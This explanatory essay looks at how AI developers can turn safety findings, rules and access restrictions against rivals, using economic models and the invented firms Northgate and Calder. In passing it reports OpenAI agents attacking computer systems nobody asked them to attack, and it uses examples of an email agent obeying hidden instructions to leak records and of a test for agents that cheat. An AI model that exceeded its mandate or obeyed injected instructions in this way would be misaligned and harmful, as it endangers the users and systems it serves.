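# Safety Research as a Competitive Weapon Among AI Developers

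## What does it mean to use safety research against a competitor?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also do much of the research into their dangers. They test what the models can do, publish some of the results, add safeguards to their products and tell governments what the law should require. This work can protect the public, but it can also cause a competing company to lose customers, money or access to technology. Critics had accused developers of hype and of seeking rules that suited themselves before the argument over the purpose of this research intensified again in the autumn of 2026.

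In September 2026, the heads of two leading developers warned that the technology they sell was becoming dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Four days after Altman's speech, the Associated Press (AP) asked "What do they have to gain?" in a story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The AP answered that the companies had political goals ahead of the US midterm elections, and that they and their investors stood to make money from stock market listings.

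A company can gain from safety work both through its effect on voters and investors and because a rival loses by it. How a rival loses depends on who the rivals and their customers are.

### The market for AI models

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is owned by the rocket company SpaceX. Their positions shift quickly. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had pursued business customers early, but warned that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Anthropic then took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought it had struggled in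 those months relative to OpenAI and others.

Developers release AI models as either closed or open-weight. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a hosting company the developer has licensed, and the developer can watch for abuse and shut abusers out. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the model once people have copied it. The two kinds of developer therefore have different reasons to fear a safety rule.

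A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, or tends to. A tester might measure ability by asking the model to break into a protected computer, and tendency by giving it an ordinary office task with an easy way to cheat and seeing whether it cheats. Developers report the results in a system card, a document that usually comes out with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer normally picks the tests and writes the card, so readers depend heavily on its word. An independent evaluator, one that is neither the model's developer nor a competitor, can check the developer's claims.

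Businesses and governments have the most reason to care about safety findings. A company that lets an AI agent read its files and run its software risks having the agent leak data, delete it or obey an intruder. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe risks much less. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year. Customers of that size also consider price and quality, so it is hard to say how much of the revenue depends on a reputation for safety. But with contracts this large, a safety finding can shift a lot of revenue by changing only a few buyers' minds.

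### Findings, rules and access

Safety work can hurt a rival in three ways. A finding can drive away its customers, a rule can raise its costs, and a safeguard can deny it access to something it needs. Two invented companies, Northgate and Calder, show how each works.

Suppose both companies sell AI agents that answer email for large firms. Northgate's researchers test Calder's agent and find that an instruction hidden in an incoming message makes it send out private records in 8 attempts out of 100. They publish the result, and an insurance company that was about to sign with Calder signs with Northgate instead. The finding may be sound, and the insurer's clients may be safer. But if Northgate's own agent fails in 12 attempts out of 100 and Northgate has not disclosed this, the insurer has chosen the agent that leaks records more often. Selective disclosure means publishing the results that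 help the publisher and withholding the rest.

Amodei's essay is a real example of one developer drawing attention to another's failure. One of his two reasons for slowing down was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei added that it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A customer choosing between the two companies could still see this as a reason to avoid OpenAI.

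The second route is legislation. Northgate asks the legislature to require a $5 million outside audit before the release of any new model. Northgate has revenue of $10 billion a year and already pays for such audits. Calder has revenue of $50 million, releases one model a year and has never paid for an audit. The law adds nothing to Northgate's costs and takes a tenth of Calder's revenue. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains because its competitors' costs go up by more than its own. Dave Karpf makes a charge of this kind against Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

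A developer can use safety research to justify denying competitors access to its product. Northgate sells access to its model over the internet, and Calder's engineers use the model to produce sample answers for training Calder's own model, a practice called distillation. Northgate announces that models trained this way will lack its protections against misuse by terrorists, and it closes the accounts of every company that trains its own models. The worry may be well founded, but Calder still loses its source of training data and can no longer use Northgate's model for work unrelated to distillation.

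These routes need the cooperation of different people. A finding harms Calder only if buyers hear of it and believe it, and Calder can respond with its own tests. A rule needs a government to adopt it, and once in force it binds Calder whether or not anyone still believes the reasons for it, but it also binds Northgate. Northgate can close accounts in an afternoon without anyone's agreement. A company may also use one route to help with another, for example by presenting its published finding about a rival's agent to a legislative committee as evidence that the law should require audits.

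Safety research can harm a rival without anyone having behaved badly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and he calls the result a race to the top. That kind of competition works only if less safe companies lose business to safer ones. It matters whether a rival loses business because its product is more dangerous or for a reason that has little to do with danger, such as the company's size.

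### Truth, benefit and motive

Disputes about this conduct often fail to separate whether the safety claim is true, whom it benefits, and why the company made it. Each question requires different evidence. Other researchers can check a finding by repeating the test. Learning who benefits requires comparing each company's costs and sales with and without the claim, rule or safeguard. Motive is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is usually what a company wrote in private, what it said before it had anything to sell, and what it does when safety costs it money.

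A developer's motive for making a safety claim does not determine whether the claim is true. Northgate's figure of 8 in 100 may be exactly right even if Northgate published it only to win the insurer's contract. Suppose instead that a Northgate researcher reads laboratory instructions written by Calder's model, sincerely believes that they would let an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and issues a public warning. A virologist then examines the instructions and finds that they could not work. The warning was honest but false, and Calder may have lost customers over it anyway.

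The people whom the Associated Press quoted in September were in effect answering different questions. The agency had asked who would benefit. President Trump, who has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", was denying that the warnings were true. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies bear on motive, since Anthropic's suggests that its concern is older than the stock listings, and OpenAI's that it will give something up for that concern. Neither reply shows who would benefit if the companies got the rules they wanted.

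Karpf, by contrast, separates the questions. He calls Amodei's proposals "all potentially good ideas", says that all of them benefit Anthropic, and thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic will revise the proposals once they get in its way, and that an industry should not design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still agree with these objections.

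A developer's sincerity about safety may even be worse for its competitors. Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to favour its business aggressively. If he is right, evidence that Anthropic is sincere gives no reason to expect it to compete less aggressively.

The most thorough defence of the companies' motives comes from the essayist Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He lists three motives that critics allege. The companies may be advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of office work. They may be distracting the public from present harms. Or they may be seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false". He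 cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points to a record of Amodei debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The survey makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the fear, though a widespread fear can still be mistaken. The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says. But neither does much to show who gains from a particular audit rule in 2026. Someone who has held a belief for thirteen years can still propose, from several rules that would serve it, the one his own company can most easily afford.

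If the advertising theory were right, the warnings should be strongest in documents written for investors. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock listing. Nolan, in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), quoted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought the same document played the danger down "quite a lot". They may both be right, since Nolan was comparing it with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz with his own view of the danger. Mowshowitz's reading counts only slightly against the advertising theory, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus. Lawyers shape the wording with that in mind, so it is weak evidence of what executives want investors to feel.

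A safety stance does not always benefit the company that takes it, and can instead help its competitors. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court over the designation in October. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

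Anthropic in particular may have more than one motive. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. A decision that served both safety and sales would fit that obligation.

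### Overstated safety and neglected safety

Two other complaints about AI developers often come up in the same arguments. One is that a company exaggerates how safe it is. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces that the nonprofit signed a joint statement in November 2026. The statement contrasts Anthropic's "safety" branding with what the signatories see as a reckless attempt to build AI that improves itself. If the charge is right, Anthropic has misled its customers, its investors and the public. An exaggerated safety claim can draw business away from rivals, but checking it requires examining the company that makes it, whereas checking a finding against a rival requires testing the rival's product and, for a fair comparison, the publisher's own.

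The other complaint is that companies cut safety work to release their models sooner, which Amodei and many others call a race to the bottom. These companies gain by testing less, while a company that uses safety research against a competitor gains by testing, publishing, lobbying or blocking more. Measures against cutting safety work can therefore make it easier to use safety research as a weapon. Legislators who think developers are skipping tests will want to make tests compulsory, and a developer that already employs a large testing staff has a commercial reason to help them draft the law.

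## When does a costly safety rule pay the firm that asks for it?

Companies that ask for stricter safety laws usually have to obey them too. They pay for tests, hire auditors or hold back products, but some still earn higher profits than before because the law costs their competitors more. In the 1980s, economists worked out when this happens, using cases from coal mining and retailing.

### Raising rivals' costs

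*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argued that a firm can hurt a competitor more effectively by raising the competitor's costs than by predatory pricing, which had long worried antitrust lawyers. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up, then puts its prices back up. The large firm gives up money now for uncertain profits later, and it loses money faster than its victim because it sells more. When a firm instead raises its competitor's costs, the competitor cuts back its output, and the firm can immediately charge more or sell more, whether or not the competitor ever leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut competitors out while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

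By their test, the strategy is profitable if it would raise the price the firm could get for its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

A small example shows how this works. Firms A and B sell the same product, at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 40 to make. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, which economists call Cournot competition. A's best output is then

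(100 − 2 × A's unit cost + B's unit cost) ÷ 3

and B's is the same with the two costs swapped. Each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 20 on each of 20 units, or 400.

A safety rule now adds 2 to A's unit cost and 10 to B's, perhaps because A has already built most of the equipment. A makes 22 units and B makes 14, and the price rises to 64. B earns 196. A earns 484, which is 84 more than before the rule, despite its higher unit cost.

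In this market a firm's profit is the square of its output, so A gains whenever its output rises. Adding 1 to A's unit cost lowers A's output by twice as much as adding 1 to B's unit cost raises it. A therefore gains only if B's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. A rule that added 6 to A's unit cost and 10 to B's would hurt B more than A, but it would also reduce A's profit to 374.

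Salop and Scheffman's test gives the same answer. If A kept making 20 units, B would respond to its higher cost by making fewer, and the price would rise by half of B's extra cost of 10. That increase of 5 is more than the 2 that the rule adds to A's cost. With only two firms, A gains if B's cost rises by more than twice as much as A's. If A had nine identical competitors that all cut output, it would gain once their costs rose by more than about 1.11 times as much as its own.

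Before counting the harm it prevents, the rule leaves the market as a whole 272 worse off. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 152, from 800 to 648. B loses 204 and A gains 84. If the rule prevents 350 of damage to bystanders, everyone taken together is 78 better off, but if it prevents only 200, they are 72 worse off. A gains 84 in both cases, so its gain does not show whether the rule is a good one.

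### A rule that costs both firms the same

Some safety costs do not depend on how much a company sells. An outside audit of an AI model, for example, may cost the same whether the model will have a thousand users or a million. A fixed cost like this does not change either firm's most profitable output. While both firms stay in business, the price remains 60 and each earns less, so the rule can raise A's profit only if it drives B out.

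A safety rule can raise one firm's profit even when it costs both firms the same amount. Suppose the rule costs each firm 450. If they share the market, each earns 400 before paying for the rule and loses 50 after, so they cannot both survive. The remaining firm has the market to itself. It sells 30 units at 70 each and earns 900, which leaves 450 after paying for the rule, 50 more than it earned when there was no rule and it shared the market.

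Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that this can happen in a wide range of markets. The firm that raises the cost may even be less efficient than its rival or pay more of the cost. In the example, A would still gain from the rule if it cost A 490 and B only 410.

They also explain why the firm that asked for the rule is likely to be the one that stays in the market. If A had planned to leave, it would have been better off not asking, and B can work this out. B therefore expects A to stay and produce 30 units, as a firm with no competitor would. B's best response is to make 15 units, which would earn it 225 before paying for the rule. A rule costing only 226 might therefore be enough to drive B out, and A would keep 674.

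But A takes a risk by asking for the rule. If the rule costs 390 and B stays in the market anyway, each firm earns only 10. If it costs more than 500, A would earn less than its original 400 even as a monopoly. The strategy is much safer against a competitor as small as the invented company Calder, which would spend a tenth of its revenue on a single audit.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm is unlikely to get a law passed by explaining that the law would hurt a competitor. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that such a firm can find help from groups that want the same law for other reasons. He called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". For much of the twentieth century, Baptists and other evangelical Christians in the United States campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, did more business when the legal shops were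 closed.

The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and later help make sure the police enforce it, while the bootleggers have money at stake and can lobby in private. Yandle's theory predicts that such a pair will succeed more often than a campaign with only one kind of supporter. In 2014, liquor stores in the "wet" counties of Arkansas feared losing customers to new shops in the "dry" counties, so they joined local religious leaders in opposing statewide legal alcohol sales. Economists often use the idea, but it has been tested little.

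The companies and the campaigners need not coordinate. In a 2014 book, Yandle and a co-author distinguished cases in which both push for the same rule independently, cases in which the companies fund the campaigners, and cases in which companies adopt moral language because no organised moral campaign exists. The last case fits AI poorly, since nonprofits and academics with no models to sell also warn of catastrophe. An AI developer can also be both company and campaigner, which is roughly how Karpf sees Anthropic.

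Such an alliance can produce a worse law than the moral supporters could have had. A tax on Sunday sales might reduce drinking as much as a ban and also raise money, but it would help the bootleggers less. Firm A faces a similar choice. The table compares the two rules above with a third, which adds 4 to each firm's unit cost.

| | No rule | Adds 2 to A's unit cost, 10 to B's | Costs each firm 450 | Adds 4 to both unit costs |
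|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 64 | 70 | 62.7 |
| A's profit | 400 | 484 | 450 | 348 |
| B's profit | 400 | 196 | 0 (leaves) | 348 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 648 | 450 | 697 |
| Loss to the market as a whole | – | 272 | 700 | 206 |

If all three rules prevented the same harm, the public should want the one that adds 4 to both firms' costs. A would lose money under that rule and gain under either of the others. A campaigner who cares only about the harm might accept any of the three, and so might support the one that A drafted.

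### Complying first and asking for the rule afterwards

Regulators often do not know how much it would cost to make an industry safer, and they learn this partly by watching what companies do. A company can therefore influence a future rule by investing in safety.

In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) modelled a regulator that announces a pollution standard, sees how much firms spend on making compliance cheaper, and then revises the standard. A firm that finds a cheaper method can expect a stricter standard, which raises its own costs and so discourages research. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But the stricter standard also raises competitors' costs, which gives the firm a reason to do more research if they have fallen behind.

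Puller solved the model numerically for particular costs and demand. A monopolist did no research, and the regulator set a standard that removed 77% of the harm per unit of output, when 93% would have been ideal. With two competing firms, the standard reached 97%, against an ideal of 99%. Neither firm could safely hold back its research, because a rival that went ahead could raise the costs of the firm that held back.

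A firm with only a modest cost advantage had little reason to do extra research, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep its competitor in business. The motive also faded when competitors could easily copy the new technology. Once 80% of each firm's technology leaked to the other, both stopped doing research and the standard fell to 90%. Puller warns that the numbers depend heavily on his assumptions.

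The type of rule also matters. Under a pollution tax, a firm's research can reduce its competitors' costs instead of raising them, because the regulator can lower the tax when cleaner technology becomes available.

Unlike Puller's regulator, the government in Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) cannot observe what compliance costs and has no reason to take a company's word for it. His argument also applies to firms A and B. In this example, the rule would prevent 350 of harm a year. If it adds 2 to A's unit cost and 10 to B's, the market loses 272 a year and the rule is worth having. If it adds 6 and 14, the market loses 457 a year and the rule does more harm than good. Only the firms know which is true. A profits from the rule either way, by 84 a year in the first case and 27 in the second, so the government learns nothing when A says that compliance is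 cheap.

A can show that compliance is cheap by adopting the safer method a year early while B carries on as before. If the method adds 2 to A's unit cost, A's profit that year falls from 400 to 348, and A recovers the loss in about seven months under the rule. If it adds 6, A's profit falls to 256, and recovering the loss would take more than five years. When companies expect the rule to last three years, A will comply early only if compliance is cheap, so the government can safely infer from early compliance that it is.

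The signal is less reliable when the rule will last longer. Over ten years, A could recover the cost of early compliance even if the method added 6 a unit, so A might comply early just to make the rule look affordable. The government would then sometimes adopt a rule that does more harm than good, a result Denicolò calls "over-overcompliance".

Some companies also go beyond the law hoping to attract customers who care about safety, and others hoping to show that no new law is needed. Denicolò points out that a company trying to prevent a law should oppose it, whereas a company using early compliance as a signal may lobby for it, as DuPont did for limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

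Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the law to require testing it already does. That would fit Denicolò's account, but it would equally fit a company that thinks testing is necessary, and so tests its own models and wants its competitors to test theirs.

### Rules as relief from a race

In most of these examples, the firm that asks for a rule gains because a competitor loses. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason a firm might want a rule even if no competitor loses. It models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, which is worth a great deal, but leaves less for reducing the chance of a catastrophe that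 would hurt every company, no matter which one caused it.

In a simplified race with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If there were a catastrophe, each would lose 100 and neither would collect the prize.

- If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each is equally likely to win. On average each gets 35.
- If both rush, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and each gets 5.
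- If only one rushes, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Without a catastrophe the one that rushes wins four times out of five. It gets 44 on average, and the careful one loses 4.

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 5 each, when they would get 35 each if both were careful. A rule that made both careful would be worth 30 to each, so either might sincerely ask for it while still rushing until it took effect. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that companies may sometimes support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". He also said that such calls need not be purely public-spirited.

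In the full model, companies can choose any mix of speed and safety. When more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk goes up. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average. The same can happen in the example. If a catastrophe costs each company 150 instead of 100, rushing leaves each of them at −10, but a company that slowed down alone would be at −14. This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. In the model, a company can also reduce the risk on its own if it can convincingly commit to going slower, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too.

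In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider two companies that share revenue. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Suitable safety standards on both companies can leave both better off than having no rules, because each can rely on the other to do its part. But a weak standard on the second company alone can make the final product less safe, because the first company can spend less on safety, knowing that the law will force its partner to make up the difference. The first company often ends up with more of the profit.

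The race explanation requires that companies believe in the danger, whether or not it is real, and that being first is worth a lot. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to release AI too early, but that companies may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a competitor's experience. A company that prefers to wait and learn does not need a law to slow it down.

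### Telling the two explanations apart

The best evidence of a company's motive is probably how it reacts when compliance becomes cheaper for its competitors. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should resist the change, since Firm A's gain disappears if B's extra cost falls from 10 to 4. A company that wants relief from a race needs its competitors to be careful but gains nothing if being careful costs them more. It should be willing to publish its testing methods, share its safeguards and accept simpler paperwork for small companies, provided those companies' models must meet the same standard. Puller's result on copying supports this test, because a company that gives away its safety technology loses most of the cost advantage that a stricter rule would bring.

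The rule's effect on the company itself also matters. Raising rivals' costs works best with rules that the company already meets or can meet cheaply. A company caught in a race should be willing to accept a rule that delays its own next model or makes it spend much more on safety, as long as its closest competitors face the same rule. After such a rule takes effect, the company's spending and release dates should change. If they stay the same while prices rise and a competitor shrinks, raising rivals' costs is the better explanation.

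Which companies a proposal covers is another clue. A rule can relieve the pressure of a race only if it binds the companies most likely to win. A rule that mainly burdens companies too far behind to win does little to make the race safer, though it may protect the leaders' sales. Similarly, a company that builds general-purpose models and wants safety duties to fall only on the businesses that adapt them may be seeking the larger share of profit that Laufer and colleagues describe.

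Support from competitors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule they agree on may let them either escape a dangerous race or charge more. In the race example, both companies would welcome the rule, whereas B would fight the rule that cuts its profit to 196. But *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that a measure that raises everyone's costs can sometimes increase the competitors' profits too. This can happen when the price rises by more than their average costs, so that customers pay for the measure.

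The departure of competitors does not settle the question either. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs might hope for it, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race with fewer companies can be safer, and Dziuda told the Harris School that good policy may include limiting the number of companies. A large developer could therefore support a rule that drives out small ones and sincerely believe that it makes everyone safer, while also profiting from the reduced competition.

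Cost advantages change over time, so outsiders can check whether a company's position changes with its interests. If a company keeps asking for the same rule after a competitor finds a cheaper way to comply, it is hard to argue that the company wanted the rule only to raise that competitor's costs.

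## When do rival firms' disclosures inform the public, and when do they mislead it?

A company can publish only the safety findings that help it sell. In 1981 two economists showed separately that, under certain conditions, buyers still learn everything the seller knows, even if the seller has no competitors. Those conditions often fail for AI safety research. Competition partly makes up for this, because companies have a reason to expose faults in each other's products, but they have much less reason to expose a danger that all their products share.

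### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

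Economists call this argument unravelling. Suppose ten companies sell email agents that leak records in 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of attempts, and none has published its rate. Buyers assume the average, 5.5%, for all of them. The five safest companies can do better by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent companies average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% publish too. The average among the rest rises to 9%, and the company at 8% publishes, then the one at 9%. Only the worst company is still silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

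Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. In his model, buyers treat anything withheld as unfavourable, which he calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or check before the sale. A warranty can then replace disclosure if both sides can later see whether the product has failed. If a supplier will pay in full for every leak its agent causes, the customer does not need to know the leak rate. If the supplier offers less than full cover, the customer should suspect that the agent is worse than it looks. A warranty could work for leaked records if customers can trace a leak to the agent, but not for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one.

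### When nobody knows whether a company ran a test

Unravelling depends on several assumptions, and safety research strains all of them.

- Buyers can check a claim cheaply. Anyone can count apples, but checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and access to the model, and publishing the details might itself be dangerous.
- Explaining a result costs nothing. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who could explain his work on ulcers to a patient only by teaching him four years of medicine. Few buyers of AI models can interpret a long technical report.
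- Sellers do not lie. The law can punish a false leak rate more easily than a vague boast. Beales, Craswell and Salop (1980), in *Information Remedies for Consumer Protection*, warned that if companies have to substantiate factual claims, they may switch to claims that nobody can verify.
- Buyers notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Someone who has never heard of hidden instructions in email will not wonder why a company has published no test for them.
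- Buyers know what the seller knows. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

The last assumption is the most serious problem, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular test. Milgrom suggested modelling this by making the number of results uncertain, but did not pursue the idea.

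Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that Calder, an invented company, has tested its agent. A test is equally likely to give any safety score from 0 to 100, so buyers value an agent they know is untested at 50. Calder will publish a good score and hide a bad one. When buyers hear nothing, they cannot tell whether Calder hid a bad score or never ran the test. If they weigh both possibilities correctly, they should treat silence as a score of about 41.

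If Calder's agent scored 10, Calder can stay silent and sell it as if it had scored 41. If Calder has not run the test, buyers also treat its agent as if it had scored 41, instead of 50, because Calder cannot prove that it is not hiding a score. If buyers were 90% sure that Calder had tested its agent, they would treat silence as a score of 24. If they were certain, they would treat it as 0, and unravelling would be complete.

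Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that the more evidence readers expect a company to have, the less favourably they respond to whatever it discloses. A company with bad results therefore benefits when readers are unsure how much testing it does. If everyone knew that developers ran a standard set of tests, readers would be far more suspicious of a missing result.

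Selected evidence can help or hurt a reader who knows it was selected. In the model in *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), a researcher can hand-pick the subjects of a trial or the results to report, and the evaluator knows this. Whether the manipulation leaves the evaluator better or worse off depends on how much it takes to persuade her.

### Companies with opposing interests

Readers with less knowledge or suspicion may still learn the truth if companies argue with each other. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies people who try to influence a decision by presenting evidence that the decision-maker can verify. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need these parties to compete. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it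 can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

Suppose a buyer takes the evidence he has seen at face value and so thinks too well of Calder's agent. Calder's competitor Northgate loses sales as a result, so it shows him the evidence against Calder. If he then thinks too badly of Calder, Calder shows him the evidence in its favour. They stop only when neither company can gain by showing him more. For this process to reveal the truth, according to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), at least one of the parties must want the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is. That party must also have the evidence and be able to prove it.

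Suppose two companies, Northgate and Calder, have equally safe models, and each of ten independent tests is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least three tests favour Northgate is 968 in 1,024, or about 94.5%. Northgate can therefore nearly always announce, truthfully, that its model beat Calder's on three safety tests.

How much the announcement should persuade anyone depends on how Northgate got those three wins. Suppose a reader does not know that the models are equally safe. She thinks Northgate's model is either safer, with a 70% chance of winning each test, or less safe, with a 30% chance. Before she hears of the three wins, she considers the two possibilities equally likely.

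| How Northgate arrived at the three wins | Chance that its model is the safer one |
|---|---|
| It ran three tests and won them all | 93% |
| It ran ten tests and shows exactly three wins whenever it has them | 62% |
| It ran ten tests and publishes every win | 3% |

In the last case, the reader can infer seven losses from the missing results, as Grossman's buyers would. But a reader who does not know that Northgate ran ten tests will probably assume the first case and be far too impressed.

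If Calder also publishes its wins, readers see all ten results and can count them without knowing how many tests there were or thinking about anyone's motives. If Northgate won six and Calder four, readers will rightly conclude that the tests show little difference.

This correction works only if both companies have results from the same tests. If each designs its own, each can choose tasks that suit its model, and readers cannot combine the two sets of results. Both companies also need to reach the same readers. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out the others with useless messages, which may be too optimistic when one company has a much larger publicity budget.

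Competition can even reduce disclosure when companies can test only their own products. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies whose drugs each work for 20% of patients. Each company can publish information that lets patients know whether its own drug would work for them. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

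Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither publishes and to 34% if both do. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its silent competitor to 40%, because most patients learn that the publisher's drug will not work for them, and many of them buy the competitor's. Each company therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If each company could publish the same information about the other's drug, it would gain by doing so, and patients could learn everything.

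AI developers are in this second position only if they can test each other's models. They usually can once a model is on sale, but not while its developer uses it only internally. A developer that closes competitors' accounts also makes its model harder for them to examine.

Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when companies can respond to each other, each may stay silent for fear of what the other would reveal next. Northgate might hold back a damaging finding about Calder because Calder has one about Northgate. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less if it expects others to disclose more. Adding another party can then leave the reader worse off.

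### Harms that every product shares

Suppose Northgate and Calder each sell an AI agent to 500 customers. If Northgate shows that only Calder's agent leaks records, 100 customers switch to Northgate. If it shows that both agents leak, 200 customers stop using AI agents and each company loses 100. Northgate therefore has good reason to publish the first finding and withhold the second, even though the second would protect twice as many people.

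Competition therefore reveals differences between products much better than it reveals dangers they share. In the ten-test example, Northgate wins a test if its model fails 40 times in 100 and Calder's fails 45 times. Readers who see every win from both companies will learn which model is safer, but may not learn that both are unsafe.

A company has more incentive to advertise a virtue that its product shares with rival products than a shared defect. Beales and colleagues describe a margarine maker that advertises its product as free of cholesterol without mentioning that no margarine contains any. They considered this fairly harmless, because it gives one company a reason to pay for publicising a fact about every margarine. An AI developer could similarly advertise a safeguard that every developer uses.

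A related problem is that customers may care less about harms to other people. A company choosing an email agent cares whether the agent leaks its records, but may care much less whether the underlying model helps strangers commit fraud. Northgate might therefore gain few customers even if it proved that its model was safer.

Newcomers can be an exception. A firm with ten customers loses little if the whole market shrinks, so it can risk criticising everyone. But like Northgate, it gains from doing so only if its own product avoids the problem or buyers believe that it does. Newcomers are therefore most useful to the public when they build their products differently, rather than copying the leaders or building on the leaders' models.

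An established company may disclose a harm that its rivals' products also cause once it has found a cheap way to fix its own. If Northgate can stop its agent from leaking for $1 million and its rival Calder would need $20 million, Northgate can repair its own agent and then publicise the danger. The public learns of the harm, but perhaps only after Northgate has finished the repair. Northgate has no such competitive reason to publicise a harm it cannot fix.

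Companies that sell remedies, such as security firms, auditors and insurers, do not have to wait for developers to disclose problems. They can find customers by showing that every AI agent on the market leaks data. Because they profit from alarm, they may exaggerate the danger, but developers have the motive and knowledge to dispute exaggerated claims, which gives readers some protection. These companies' disclosures do not help with dangers for which nobody sells a remedy.

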